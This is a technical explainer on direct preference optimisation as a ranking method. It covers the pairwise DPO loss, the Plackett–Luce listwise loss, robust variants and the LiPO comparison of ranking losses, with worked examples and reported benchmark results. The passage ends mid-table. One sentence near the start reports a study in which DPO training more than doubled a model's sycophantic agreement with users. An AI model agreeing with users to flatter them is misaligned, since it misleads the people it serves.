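# Direct preference optimisation as a ranking objective: pairs, lists, margins and the implicit reward

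## Background: how DPO turns a pair of responses into a training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a fixed reference model as the baseline for both. Because the label records only which response was preferred, not by how much, DPO is a ranking method. It fits scores to responses so that preferred responses score higher.

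*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model, a network that outputs a number for how good a response is. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, using a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO keeps two. The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and human raters chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons.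 These leads are modest and come from small models, but DPO did not need a large lead to be useful because it was simpler to train and used less memory.

DPO is now often the middle stage of a training pipeline, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, and before reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes this sequence as typical. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through all three stages. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning without DPO, and 74.1 after the full sequence. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point difference between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning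 means little. Noise is a less likely explanation for another of their comparisons, in which more SFT on the preferred responses lowered an earlier checkpoint's score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on those responses, paired with worse ones from a much smaller model, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues note, however, that most recent open reasoning models skip preference tuning. The instruction-following models in *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, go through SFT and then an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained produces two new responses per prompt and a reward model ranks them. That report found the online form significantly better than the offline one. DPO can also teach unintended behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model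 sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not remove the effect.

### Preference data and the RLHF objective

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l is the dispreferred one (the loser). In the original recipe, both responses are sampled from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference model, π_ref. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset without having the model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the distribution the data came from.

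To get from choices to numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = exp r(x, y_1) / (exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2)) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The reward model in RLHF is a network that developers fit to the preference data under this assumption.

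With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the language model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The objective penalises this divergence because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a language model trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

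### From the objective to the loss

DPO rests on the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt. The objective is then a single average under π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). Those products do not sum to one over all responses, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that:

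Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best π is π_opt, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's has its odds relative to that response multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

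Researchers knew this solution before DPO, and it was hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is still present, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels. The probability that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l is therefore

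σ( β log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

No reward appears in this expression. The last step puts the model under training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π_opt and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. For one pair the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each pair takes four numbers: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models.

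The implicit reward, or score, of a response is s(y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is positive when training has made the response more likely than under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less likely. The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the dispreferred one, and the loss is −log σ(margin). The same substitution works under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

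Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any reward function has an equivalent score of the form DPO uses. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only at the optimum, and only if annotators choose as Bradley–Terry describes and there is enough data to determine their preferences. The equivalence is weaker in practice because a training run has a finite set of pairs, usually with a single label each, and stops well short of any optimum.

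### The example list

A small list of responses shows the quantities at work. Suppose annotators ranked three responses to one prompt A, B, C, from best to worst. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the natural logarithms of its token probabilities, so values around −100 are ordinary for a passage of text, and a longer response usually has a lower one. With β = 0.1:

| Response | Reference log-probability | Trained log-probability | Change | Score |
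|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | −120 | −116 | +4 | 0.4 |
| B | −112 | −111 | +1 | 0.1 |
| C (worst) | −100 | −105 | −5 | −0.5 |

At the start of training the two models are the same, every score is zero, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The trained model does better on all three pairs:

| Pair | Margin | Modelled chance of the right preference | Loss | Weight σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
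| A over B | 0.3 | 57% | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| A over C | 0.9 | 71% | 0.341 | 0.289 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 | 0.354 |

### The gradient, and what β does

The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference log-probabilities are constants and drop out, which leaves, for one pair,

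∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) )

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up and log π_θ(y_l|x) down with equal force, in proportion to the weight σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero. It approaches 1 when the dispreferred response scores much higher (it is about 0.95 at a margin of −3) and 0 when the preferred response scores much higher. An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the sign of the margin reversed, but the main text has the correct sign, as the derivative above confirms.

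The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline without it, which maximises the log-probability of preferred responses and minimises that of dispreferred ones. On the Reddit task, this baseline produced summaries that broke down into repeating the word "when".

In the example list, each response appears in two of the three pairs, so the pushes from those pairs combine. A gets an upward push of 0.426 + 0.289 = 0.715, and C gets a downward push of 0.289 + 0.354 = 0.643. B wins against C but loses to A, and the loss has the larger weight, so B gets a net downward push of 0.071. (Each figure still has to be multiplied by β.) A response in the middle of a ranking can rise or fall at a given step, depending on which of its comparisons has the smaller implicit reward margin (preferred minus rejected).

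β began as the price of divergence from the reference model. In the loss it has become a scale factor on log-probability ratios, and the connection between the two roles is easiest to see by changing it. Keep the log-probabilities of the example and set β = 0.5. The scores become 2.0, 0.5 and −2.5, and the margin of A over C becomes 4.5. Its loss falls to about 0.011 and so does its weight, which means training has nearly finished with that pair. With β = 0.1 the same margin would take a relative change of 45 in log-probability, where the trained model has so far managed 9. A small β therefore lets the model travel further from the reference before the pressure fades, and a large β holds it closer.

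Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Values from other recipes may not be directly comparable, because those recipes may compute the score differently. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, sets a much larger β of 5, but its version of DPO averages the log-ratios over tokens, whereas the original sums them. For a response of 100 tokens, 5 times the average is 0.05 times the sum.

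The coefficient β also does not limit how far the model can move from the reference model. In RLHF, the objective includes a KL penalty throughout training. The DPO loss has no such term, and on any single pair it keeps falling as the margin grows, though more and more slowly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if annotators would always prefer y_w to y_l, the optimal probability ratio between the two is infinite for any value of β. How far a model moves therefore also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Ettinger and colleagues found early stopping important for Olmo 3 and tuned the amount of preference data as a hyperparameter, because more data did not always help.

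### Adding a constant to every score

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting 1 from all three scores in the example gives −0.6, −0.9 and −1.5, but the margins are still 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, so the losses and weights don't change. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot show whether a response scoring 0.4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.1 on another.

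The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so their scores can all fall together even though the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' result that only one member of each family of equivalent rewards can take the form of a DPO score, because equivalent rewards differ by the same amount on every possible response, not just those in the dataset. The shifted scores correspond to log-probabilities of −126, −121 and −115 for A, B and C. All three responses are less likely than under the reference model, and the minute probability they lost has gone to responses outside the list. The loss therefore does not determine whether a preferred response gains or loses probability in absolute terms.

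### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Two common measures of how often a DPO-trained model orders a pair correctly can give completely different results. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, that is, a positive margin. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. Only reward accuracy includes the reference model in its calculation.

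In the example, reward accuracy is 100% because all three margins are positive, but ranking accuracy is zero. The trained log-probabilities of A, B and C are −116, −111 and −105, so C is the most likely response and A the least likely, the reverse of the annotators' ranking.

Chen and colleagues split the margin into two parts to show where the disagreement comes from. For A over C, the trained model contributes 0.1 × (−116 + 105) = −1.1 and the reference model contributes 0.1 × (−100 + 120) = 2.0, which sum to the margin of 0.9. C was e^20 (roughly 485 million) times as likely as A before training and is e^11 (about 60,000) times as likely afterwards. This is a large improvement, but the reference model was so far wrong that the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly.

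Which count matters depends on the use. Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as the more practical of the two, because users receive responses sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference. But they do not offer it as a measure of model quality, and length is one reason for caution. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and each extra token multiplies the response's probability by another factor below one, so a good response like A may have a low total probability just because it is longer. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length corrects for this, but it is unclear how anyone would sample text from the length-adjusted probabilities.

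## A loss on a full ranking: DPO under the Plackett–Luce model

Annotators can rank more than two responses to a prompt, but ordinary DPO can use such a ranking only after it is split into pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did this in an experiment on film reviews, sampling four completions of each prompt and forming all six possible pairs. In an appendix, they also derive a loss that uses the whole ranking at once. This loss replaces the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) had already used to analyse learning from rankings of K responses.

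### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on until only one remains. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If y_1, ..., y_K are the responses from best to worst, stage k contributes the factor

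exp r(x, y_k) / (exp r(x, y_k) + exp r(x, y_(k+1)) + ... + exp r(x, y_K))

and the probability of the ranking is the product of these factors. The last factor is always 1, because there is only one response left to pick.

From here the derivation follows the one for pairs. The reward of a response equals its score plus β log Z(x), so its exponential is exp s(y) · Z(x)^β. The factor Z(x)^β multiplies the numerator of each stage and every term in its denominator, so it cancels within each stage. With the model under training in place of the unknown optimal one, the negative logarithm of the product is the loss:

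L = sum over k of [ log( exp s(y_k) + ... + exp s(y_K) ) − s(y_k) ]

For two responses, the first stage contributes −log σ(s(y_1) − s(y_2)) and the second contributes log 1 = 0, so the total is the ordinary DPO loss.

In the example list, A, B and C have scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, and their exponentials are 1.492, 1.105 and 0.607. The model ranks A first with probability 1.492 / 3.204, or 46.6%, which contributes 0.764 to the loss. It then ranks B above C with probability 1.105 / 1.712, or 64.6%, which contributes 0.437. The total loss is 1.20, so the model gives the annotators' ranking a probability of about 30%. Before training, all six possible orders were equally likely and the loss was log 6, about 1.79.

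### How each score moves

The derivative of a stage's loss with respect to the winning response's score is that response's chance of winning the stage minus 1. For every other response still in the list, the derivative with respect to its score is its chance of winning the stage. A negative derivative means that training pushes the score up.

A takes part only in the first stage, where its derivative is 0.466 − 1 = −0.534. C loses both stages, so its derivative is 0.189 + 0.354 = +0.544. B loses the first stage and wins the second, so its derivative is 0.345 − 0.354 = −0.009. B hardly moves because its chance of coming first in the full list (34.5%) is almost the same as C's chance of beating it in the second stage (35.4%). This near-balance depends on the current scores and doesn't hold for middle responses in general. At the start of training, B had a one-in-three chance of coming first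 and C had a one-in-two chance of beating it, so B's derivative was 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.167, which pushed its score up.

To get the gradient for the model's parameters, one multiplies each derivative by β and by the gradient of that response's log-probability, then adds up the results.

As with pairs, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the three derivatives sum to zero (apart from rounding). A longer list gives more information about the gaps between its responses, but a ranking of any length cannot show whether the best response is good.

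### Compared with the sum over pairs

The obvious alternative is to add the DPO losses of all three pairs, which gives 0.554 + 0.341 + 0.437 = 1.33. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that this keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

In the example, the pair losses and Plackett–Luce agree about each pair taken alone. The chance that A ranks above B, for instance, is σ(0.3), or 57%, under both. But adding up the pair losses treats the three comparisons as independent, which allows cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. At the current scores, the two possible cycles have a combined probability of 21%, although no ranking can produce either. This is partly why the pair losses imply a probability of only 26% for the annotators' three preferences, against 30% under Plackett–Luce.

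The two losses also push the scores differently. This table gives the upward push on each score, before the multiplication by β:

| Response | Plackett–Luce, at the start | Plackett–Luce, now | Sum over pairs, at the start | Sum over pairs, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.667 | +0.534 | +1.000 | +0.715 |
| B | +0.167 | +0.009 | 0 | −0.071 |
| C | −0.833 | −0.544 | −1.000 | −0.643 |

The numbers are larger for the pairs because there are three comparisons against two choices, and a lower learning rate would compensate for that. Their relative sizes matter more. At the start, the sum over pairs pushes A up as hard as it pushes C down, while the Plackett–Luce loss pushes C down harder than it pushes A up, because C loses two choices and A wins only one. In a list of three, these differences are small and give no strong reason to expect very different models.

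### What the model assumes about annotators

Under Plackett–Luce, the ratio of two responses' chances of coming first does not depend on what else is in the list. A is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely as B to come first, whether or not C is present. de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, make the same assumption in a reinforcement learning method and note that it implies a single total order over all the items.

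Near-copies break the assumption. If an annotator choosing between A and B picks B 43% of the time, adding a paraphrase of A with the same score lowers the model's probability for B to 27%, although an annotator who cares about content would presumably still choose B about as often as before. This matters in practice because responses sampled from one language model can easily be paraphrases of one another. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes a related problem. Under Plackett–Luce, a single ranking of a list with many copies of the same two items yields many independent comparisons, which would make long lists very efficient. The paper warns that this benefit may be an artefact of the model, since a human evaluator is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

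The loss also cannot represent ties. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of an empty table with two captions, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong and neither is clearly better, so an annotator who has to put one first adds noise to the data.

Finally, the loss doesn't account for how much better one response is than the next. The label "A, B, C" is the same whether A beat B narrowly or by a wide margin. Some later methods restore this information when a reward model can supply it. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), for instance, trains image generators on groups of images with their continuous reward scores, not just their order.

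### Experiments with whole rankings

Within weeks of the DPO paper, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the successive-choice loss on language models in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their method, PRO, uses the same loss but scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the trained model, with no reference model. PRO also adds an SFT term on the best response, to keep the text fluent, and a set of temperatures based on the gaps between a reward model's scores. The temperatures are meant to penalise a slightly worse response lightly and a much worse one heavily. For a single pair, they multiply the margin by the reward gap.

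Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, then scored its outputs with a reward model not used in training. On the original pairs, PRO averaged 55.4, DPO 52.8 and plain SFT 48.8. Since a two-item ranking loss is a pairwise loss, PRO's lead over DPO on pairs must come from other differences between the methods. With a third response from Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 59.3 to 58.7. With a third response from ChatGPT, PRO led by 68.0 to 64.1.

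The ablations suggest that the full ranking mattered less than the SFT term and the temperatures. With only the first stage, which contrasts the best response with all the others, PRO's reward score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 on the Alpaca lists and from 68.0 to 67.8 on the ChatGPT lists. Removing both the SFT term and the temperatures lowered it to 32.3 and 43.2. Keeping either one prevented most of that drop, though without the SFT term the outputs overlapped less with the reference responses.

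Song and colleagues also lengthened the rankings to five responses and generally found better results, but these experiments did not test length alone. More responses from ChatGPT kept helping, while more from Alpaca added little after the first, so the quality of the new text clearly mattered. Plain SFT on the highest-scoring response improved too, from 48.8 on the original data to 63.8 once each list included a ChatGPT response. Lengthening the ranking also changed the loss, because the weight on PRO's SFT term grows from 0.05 for two responses to 0.8 for five.

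In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the DPO version of the loss, with its reference model, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, combines users' feedback on images for the same caption into a ranked list, then trains the model to prefer each image to all those below it. The feedback already implies a ranking, so no extra annotation is needed. They report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beat pairwise DPO baselines on visual quality and agreement with preferences in tests on text-to-image generation, image editing and adaptation to personal preferences.

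To create rankings for video captioning, Blume and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a detailed caption for each video and then rewrite it repeatedly, each time adding one visual error, such as a wrong object or action, and keeping the earlier ones. The captions in each resulting chain have a clear order with no ties, and because they keep the same structure and similar length, they differ in little besides the errors. The training sets contained 8,000 chains for each of two video collections.

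They then trained two small vision-language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on these chains. SFT used only the top caption, DPO used the top two, and a third method contrasted the top caption with all the rest without ordering them. The Plackett–Luce loss used the whole chain in order. On one of the collections, Claude as judge rated the relevance of the smaller model's captions at 7.57 out of 10 after DPO, 7.57 after the one-against-the-rest method and 7.67 after Plackett–Luce. The larger model scored 7.33, 7.35 and 7.46. In a human evaluation of the smaller model on 100 videos per comparison, people preferred Plackett–Luce to DPO 56% of the time and to the one-against-the-rest method 53% of the time. These samples are too small to rule out a tie in either comparison.

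The DPO baseline also saw only one pair from each chain, so its lower scores could be due to missing data as much as to a worse loss. The closest to a fair comparison is with a hinge loss on every pair in the chain, which penalises the model only when a worse caption has a higher log-probability than a better one. Plackett–Luce scored higher on relevance (7.67 against 7.58 for the smaller model, and 7.46 against 7.34 for the larger), but the two were level on descriptiveness for the smaller model, and the hinge loss was slightly ahead on the order of events for the larger. However, the hinge loss also differs in having no reference model and in giving no gradient once a pair is in the right order. The experiments include no DPO model trained on every pair, so they don't show whether modelling a ranking as successive choices works better than a plain sum over pairs.

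Blume and colleagues had to add an ordinary next-token loss to the ranking loss, because without it the models lost their ability to generate text. They also had to train the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the video frames, along with the language model. With the encoder frozen, ranking did no better than DPO on relevance (7.34 against 7.33). Presumably, no loss on the text can teach the model to rank two captions if the encoder misses the details that distinguish them.

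### When the ranking is wrong

Unlike a manufactured chain, a ranking made by people or reward models is not guaranteed to be correct. The effect of an error depends on where it falls in the ranking. In the example, swapping A and B in the label raises the loss from 1.20 to 1.41, but moving C to the top raises it to 2.22, because C is then scored as the first choice from the whole list.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, try to make the Plackett–Luce loss less sensitive to such errors. They suppose that the observed ranking deserves a probability of at least 1 − ρ, and that the remainder, up to ρ, could belong to any other ranking. Training then minimises the loss in the worst case. Since the expected loss is an average over rankings, the worst case puts all of the spare probability on whichever ranking has the highest loss:

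robust loss = (1 − ρ) · L(observed ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking)

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always orders the responses from the lowest current score to the highest, so sorting is enough to find it. A search through every possible order would have to cover more than 3.6 million orders for ten responses.

The proof swaps two neighbours in a ranking. The loss subtracts every score once, whatever the order, so a swap can change only the logarithms of the sums over the remaining responses. Suppose a response with a higher score stands directly before one with a lower score, and swap them. The sum changes only at the stage where the second of the pair is chosen, because the same responses are available at every other stage. At that stage, the higher-scoring response now remains in place of the lower-scoring one, so the sum is larger and so is the loss. Repeating such swaps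 increases the loss until no higher score stands before a lower one.

In the example, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 2.52. At ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 2.52 = 1.27. The upward push on A falls from 0.534 to 0.456, and the downward push on C falls from 0.544 to 0.476. The worst-ranking term counteracts these pushes more strongly as the scores spread out, because the loss of the reversed ranking keeps growing. With two responses, the ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, but the robust loss at ρ = 0.05 is lowest at a margin of log(0.95 / 0.05), about 2.9, and rises beyond it. If the model has the order exactly backwards, the worst ranking is the annotators' own, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss and the pushes are not reduced.

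To test the method, Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, and deliberately corrupted some of the training rankings. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbours with the closest annotation scores. A top-rank error moves a lower response to first place. They measured the results on clean rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

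| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At ρ = 0.05, the correction loses 0.015 on clean rankings and gains only 0.005 to 0.008 under moderate errors. It gains a more convincing 0.043 when every training ranking has the wrong response on top, but few real datasets can be that bad. At ρ = 0.10, the robust loss does worse than plain Plackett–Luce in every row. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ needs tuning, and these results show that the useful range can be narrow.

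Plackett–Luce also beats DPO throughout the table, but DPO was again trained on pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, not on the full ranking. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO was slightly ahead on clean rankings, at 0.298 to Plackett–Luce's 0.288.

Wu and colleagues also ran an online version, in which the model generates new responses during training and a fixed reward model ranks them. Longer lists alone did not help. GPT-4, as an outside judge, preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's response to the dataset's chosen one 25.0% of the time after training on lists of two and 23.8% after lists of four. Before online training, the rate was 24.6%. With the correction at ρ = 0.05, the rates rose to 27.7% for lists of two and 28.9% for lists of four. The smaller model showed the same pattern at ρ = 0.02, rising from 7.8% to 10.2% for lists of two and from 5.9% to 10.5% for lists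 of four.

Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model makes more mistakes when it orders more responses, and that the correction makes longer lists a useful signal. The first claim is plausible, although they did not measure the reward model's error rate. The second is weaker, because most of the gain already appeared with two responses, where the loss is pairwise. Going from two to four responses at the same ρ added only 1.2 points for the larger model and 0.3 for the smaller.

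## Seven ranking losses compared on the same lists: the LiPO study

A fair test of the Plackett–Luce loss must compare it with another loss trained on the same lists, such as DPO applied to every pair in them. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) at Google and Google DeepMind compared seven losses this way in *LiPO*, published at the NAACL conference in 2025. They took the losses from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning behind search engines.

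In learning to rank, a model scores each document for how well it answers a query. Each document in the training data has a relevance label, and a loss compares the scores with the labels. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. The score of a response is its implicit reward, and its label ψ is a number from 0 to 1, higher for a better response. Any ranking loss can then train a language model. The analogy is limited because a search engine only sorts existing documents, while a language model has to write new ones. A loss that sorts a list well may still train a model that writes poor responses, so the losses should be compared by the texts their trained models generate.

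### The seven losses

Suppose the three responses in the example list have labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This table gives the formula for each loss and the upward push on each score, before the multiplication by β:

| Loss | Formula for one list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (pointwise) | sum of (ψ − s)² | +1.000 | +0.800 | +1.200 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy (pointwise) | −sum of [ψ log σ(s) + (1 − ψ) log σ(−s)] | +0.301 | −0.025 | −0.278 |
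| Hinge (pairwise) | sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − margin) | +2.000 | 0 | −2.000 |
| Logistic (pairwise) | −sum over pairs of log σ(margin) | +0.715 | −0.071 | −0.643 |
| List-MLE (listwise) | −log of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability | +0.534 | +0.009 | −0.544 |
| Softmax (listwise) | −sum of (share of ψ) · log(share of exp s) | +0.134 | −0.012 | −0.123 |
| Lambda (listwise) | −sum over pairs of Δ · log σ(margin) | +0.186 | −0.055 | −0.131 |

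As in the earlier comparison, the signs and proportions of the pushes matter more than their overall size.

The pointwise losses fit each score to its own label without comparing responses. Squared error pushes C's score up the most, because that score, −0.5, is the furthest from its label, 0.1. But labels and log-probability ratios are on different scales, so there is no reason why C's score should equal its label.

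The pairwise losses depend only on margins. The hinge loss has a constant gradient with respect to each margin until that margin reaches 1, and a gradient of zero after that. For lists of two, it matches a version of SLiC, another alignment method from 2023. The logistic loss is the DPO loss summed over every pair.

List-MLE is the search literature's name for the Plackett–Luce loss. The softmax loss converts the labels into target shares, here 60%, 33% and 7%, and compares them with the shares implied by the current scores, 47%, 34% and 19%. The gradient on the scores is zero when the two sets of shares match, so this loss has a finite target for the gaps between scores.

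### Discounted cumulative gain and the lambda weight

Liu and colleagues make two objections to existing losses. Pairwise losses ignore the rest of the list, and both DPO and Plackett–Luce use only the order of the labels, so a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 has the same effect on training as one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The lambda loss, which search researchers developed between 2006 and 2018, addresses both objections by weighting each pair using a measure of ranking quality.

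That measure is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Each response has a gain, which depends on its label, and the measure divides this gain by a discount that grows with the response's rank:

DCG = sum over responses of (2^ψ − 1) / log2(1 + rank)

The ranks come from the model's current scores, so rank 1 goes to the response with the highest score. In the example, the gains of A, B and C are 0.866, 0.414 and 0.072, and DCG multiplies the gains at ranks 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 0.631 and 0.5. The model scores the responses in the right order, so DCG is 0.866 + 0.261 + 0.036 = 1.163, the highest possible value for these labels. The reverse order would give 0.766.

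Gradient descent cannot maximise DCG directly. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the order, so DCG stays the same and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The lambda loss instead multiplies the smooth logistic loss for each pair by the amount DCG would change if the two responses swapped places.

To find that amount, let responses i and j have gains G_i and G_j, and let d_i and d_j be the multipliers for their ranks. Before the swap, they contribute G_i · d_i + G_j · d_j to DCG. Afterwards, they contribute G_j · d_i + G_i · d_j. No other response moves, so the size of the change is

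Δ = |G_i − G_j| · |d_i − d_j|

The weight is 0.794 × 0.5 = 0.397 for A and C, 0.167 for A and B, and 0.045 for B and C. With these weights on the three pair losses, the total loss is 0.248.

The weights shift the emphasis towards the top of the list. In the table above, all-pairs DPO puts 90% of its downward push on C and 10% on B, while the lambda loss puts 70% on C and 30% on B. The lambda loss does more to lift A above both others than to separate B from C.

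Each weight also depends on where the other responses rank. If the model scored B above A, with C still last, B would rank first, so the weight for A and C would fall from 0.397 to 0.104 and the weight for B and C would rise from 0.045 to 0.171. Liu and colleagues therefore call the loss listwise, even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

With labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the original weights of 0.167, 0.397 and 0.045 shrink to 0.0036, 0.0098 and 0.0013. Their proportions hardly change, and the pair A and C still has about two-thirds of the total. The main effect is that a prompt with three nearly equal responses influences training far less than one with a clear best answer.

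### The experiment

Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned version of T5-large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters. T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, then compared every pair of responses to the same prompt. A response's label is its average probability of winning these comparisons. The label therefore depends on the other responses in the list, and if T5-XXL gives every response about an even chance of winning each comparison, all eight get labels near 0.5.

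They ran the experiment on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying helpfully in dialogues from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic (Anthropic-HH). Every loss used all eight responses, and the pairwise losses used every pair. Two models judged the results by comparing each trained model's output with the target text from supervised fine-tuning. One was T5-XXL again, as a proxy for human judgement, and the other was PaLM 2, a larger Google model that had no part in the labelling. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's output:

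| Loss | TL;DR, T5-XXL | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Anthropic-HH, T5-XXL | Anthropic-HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
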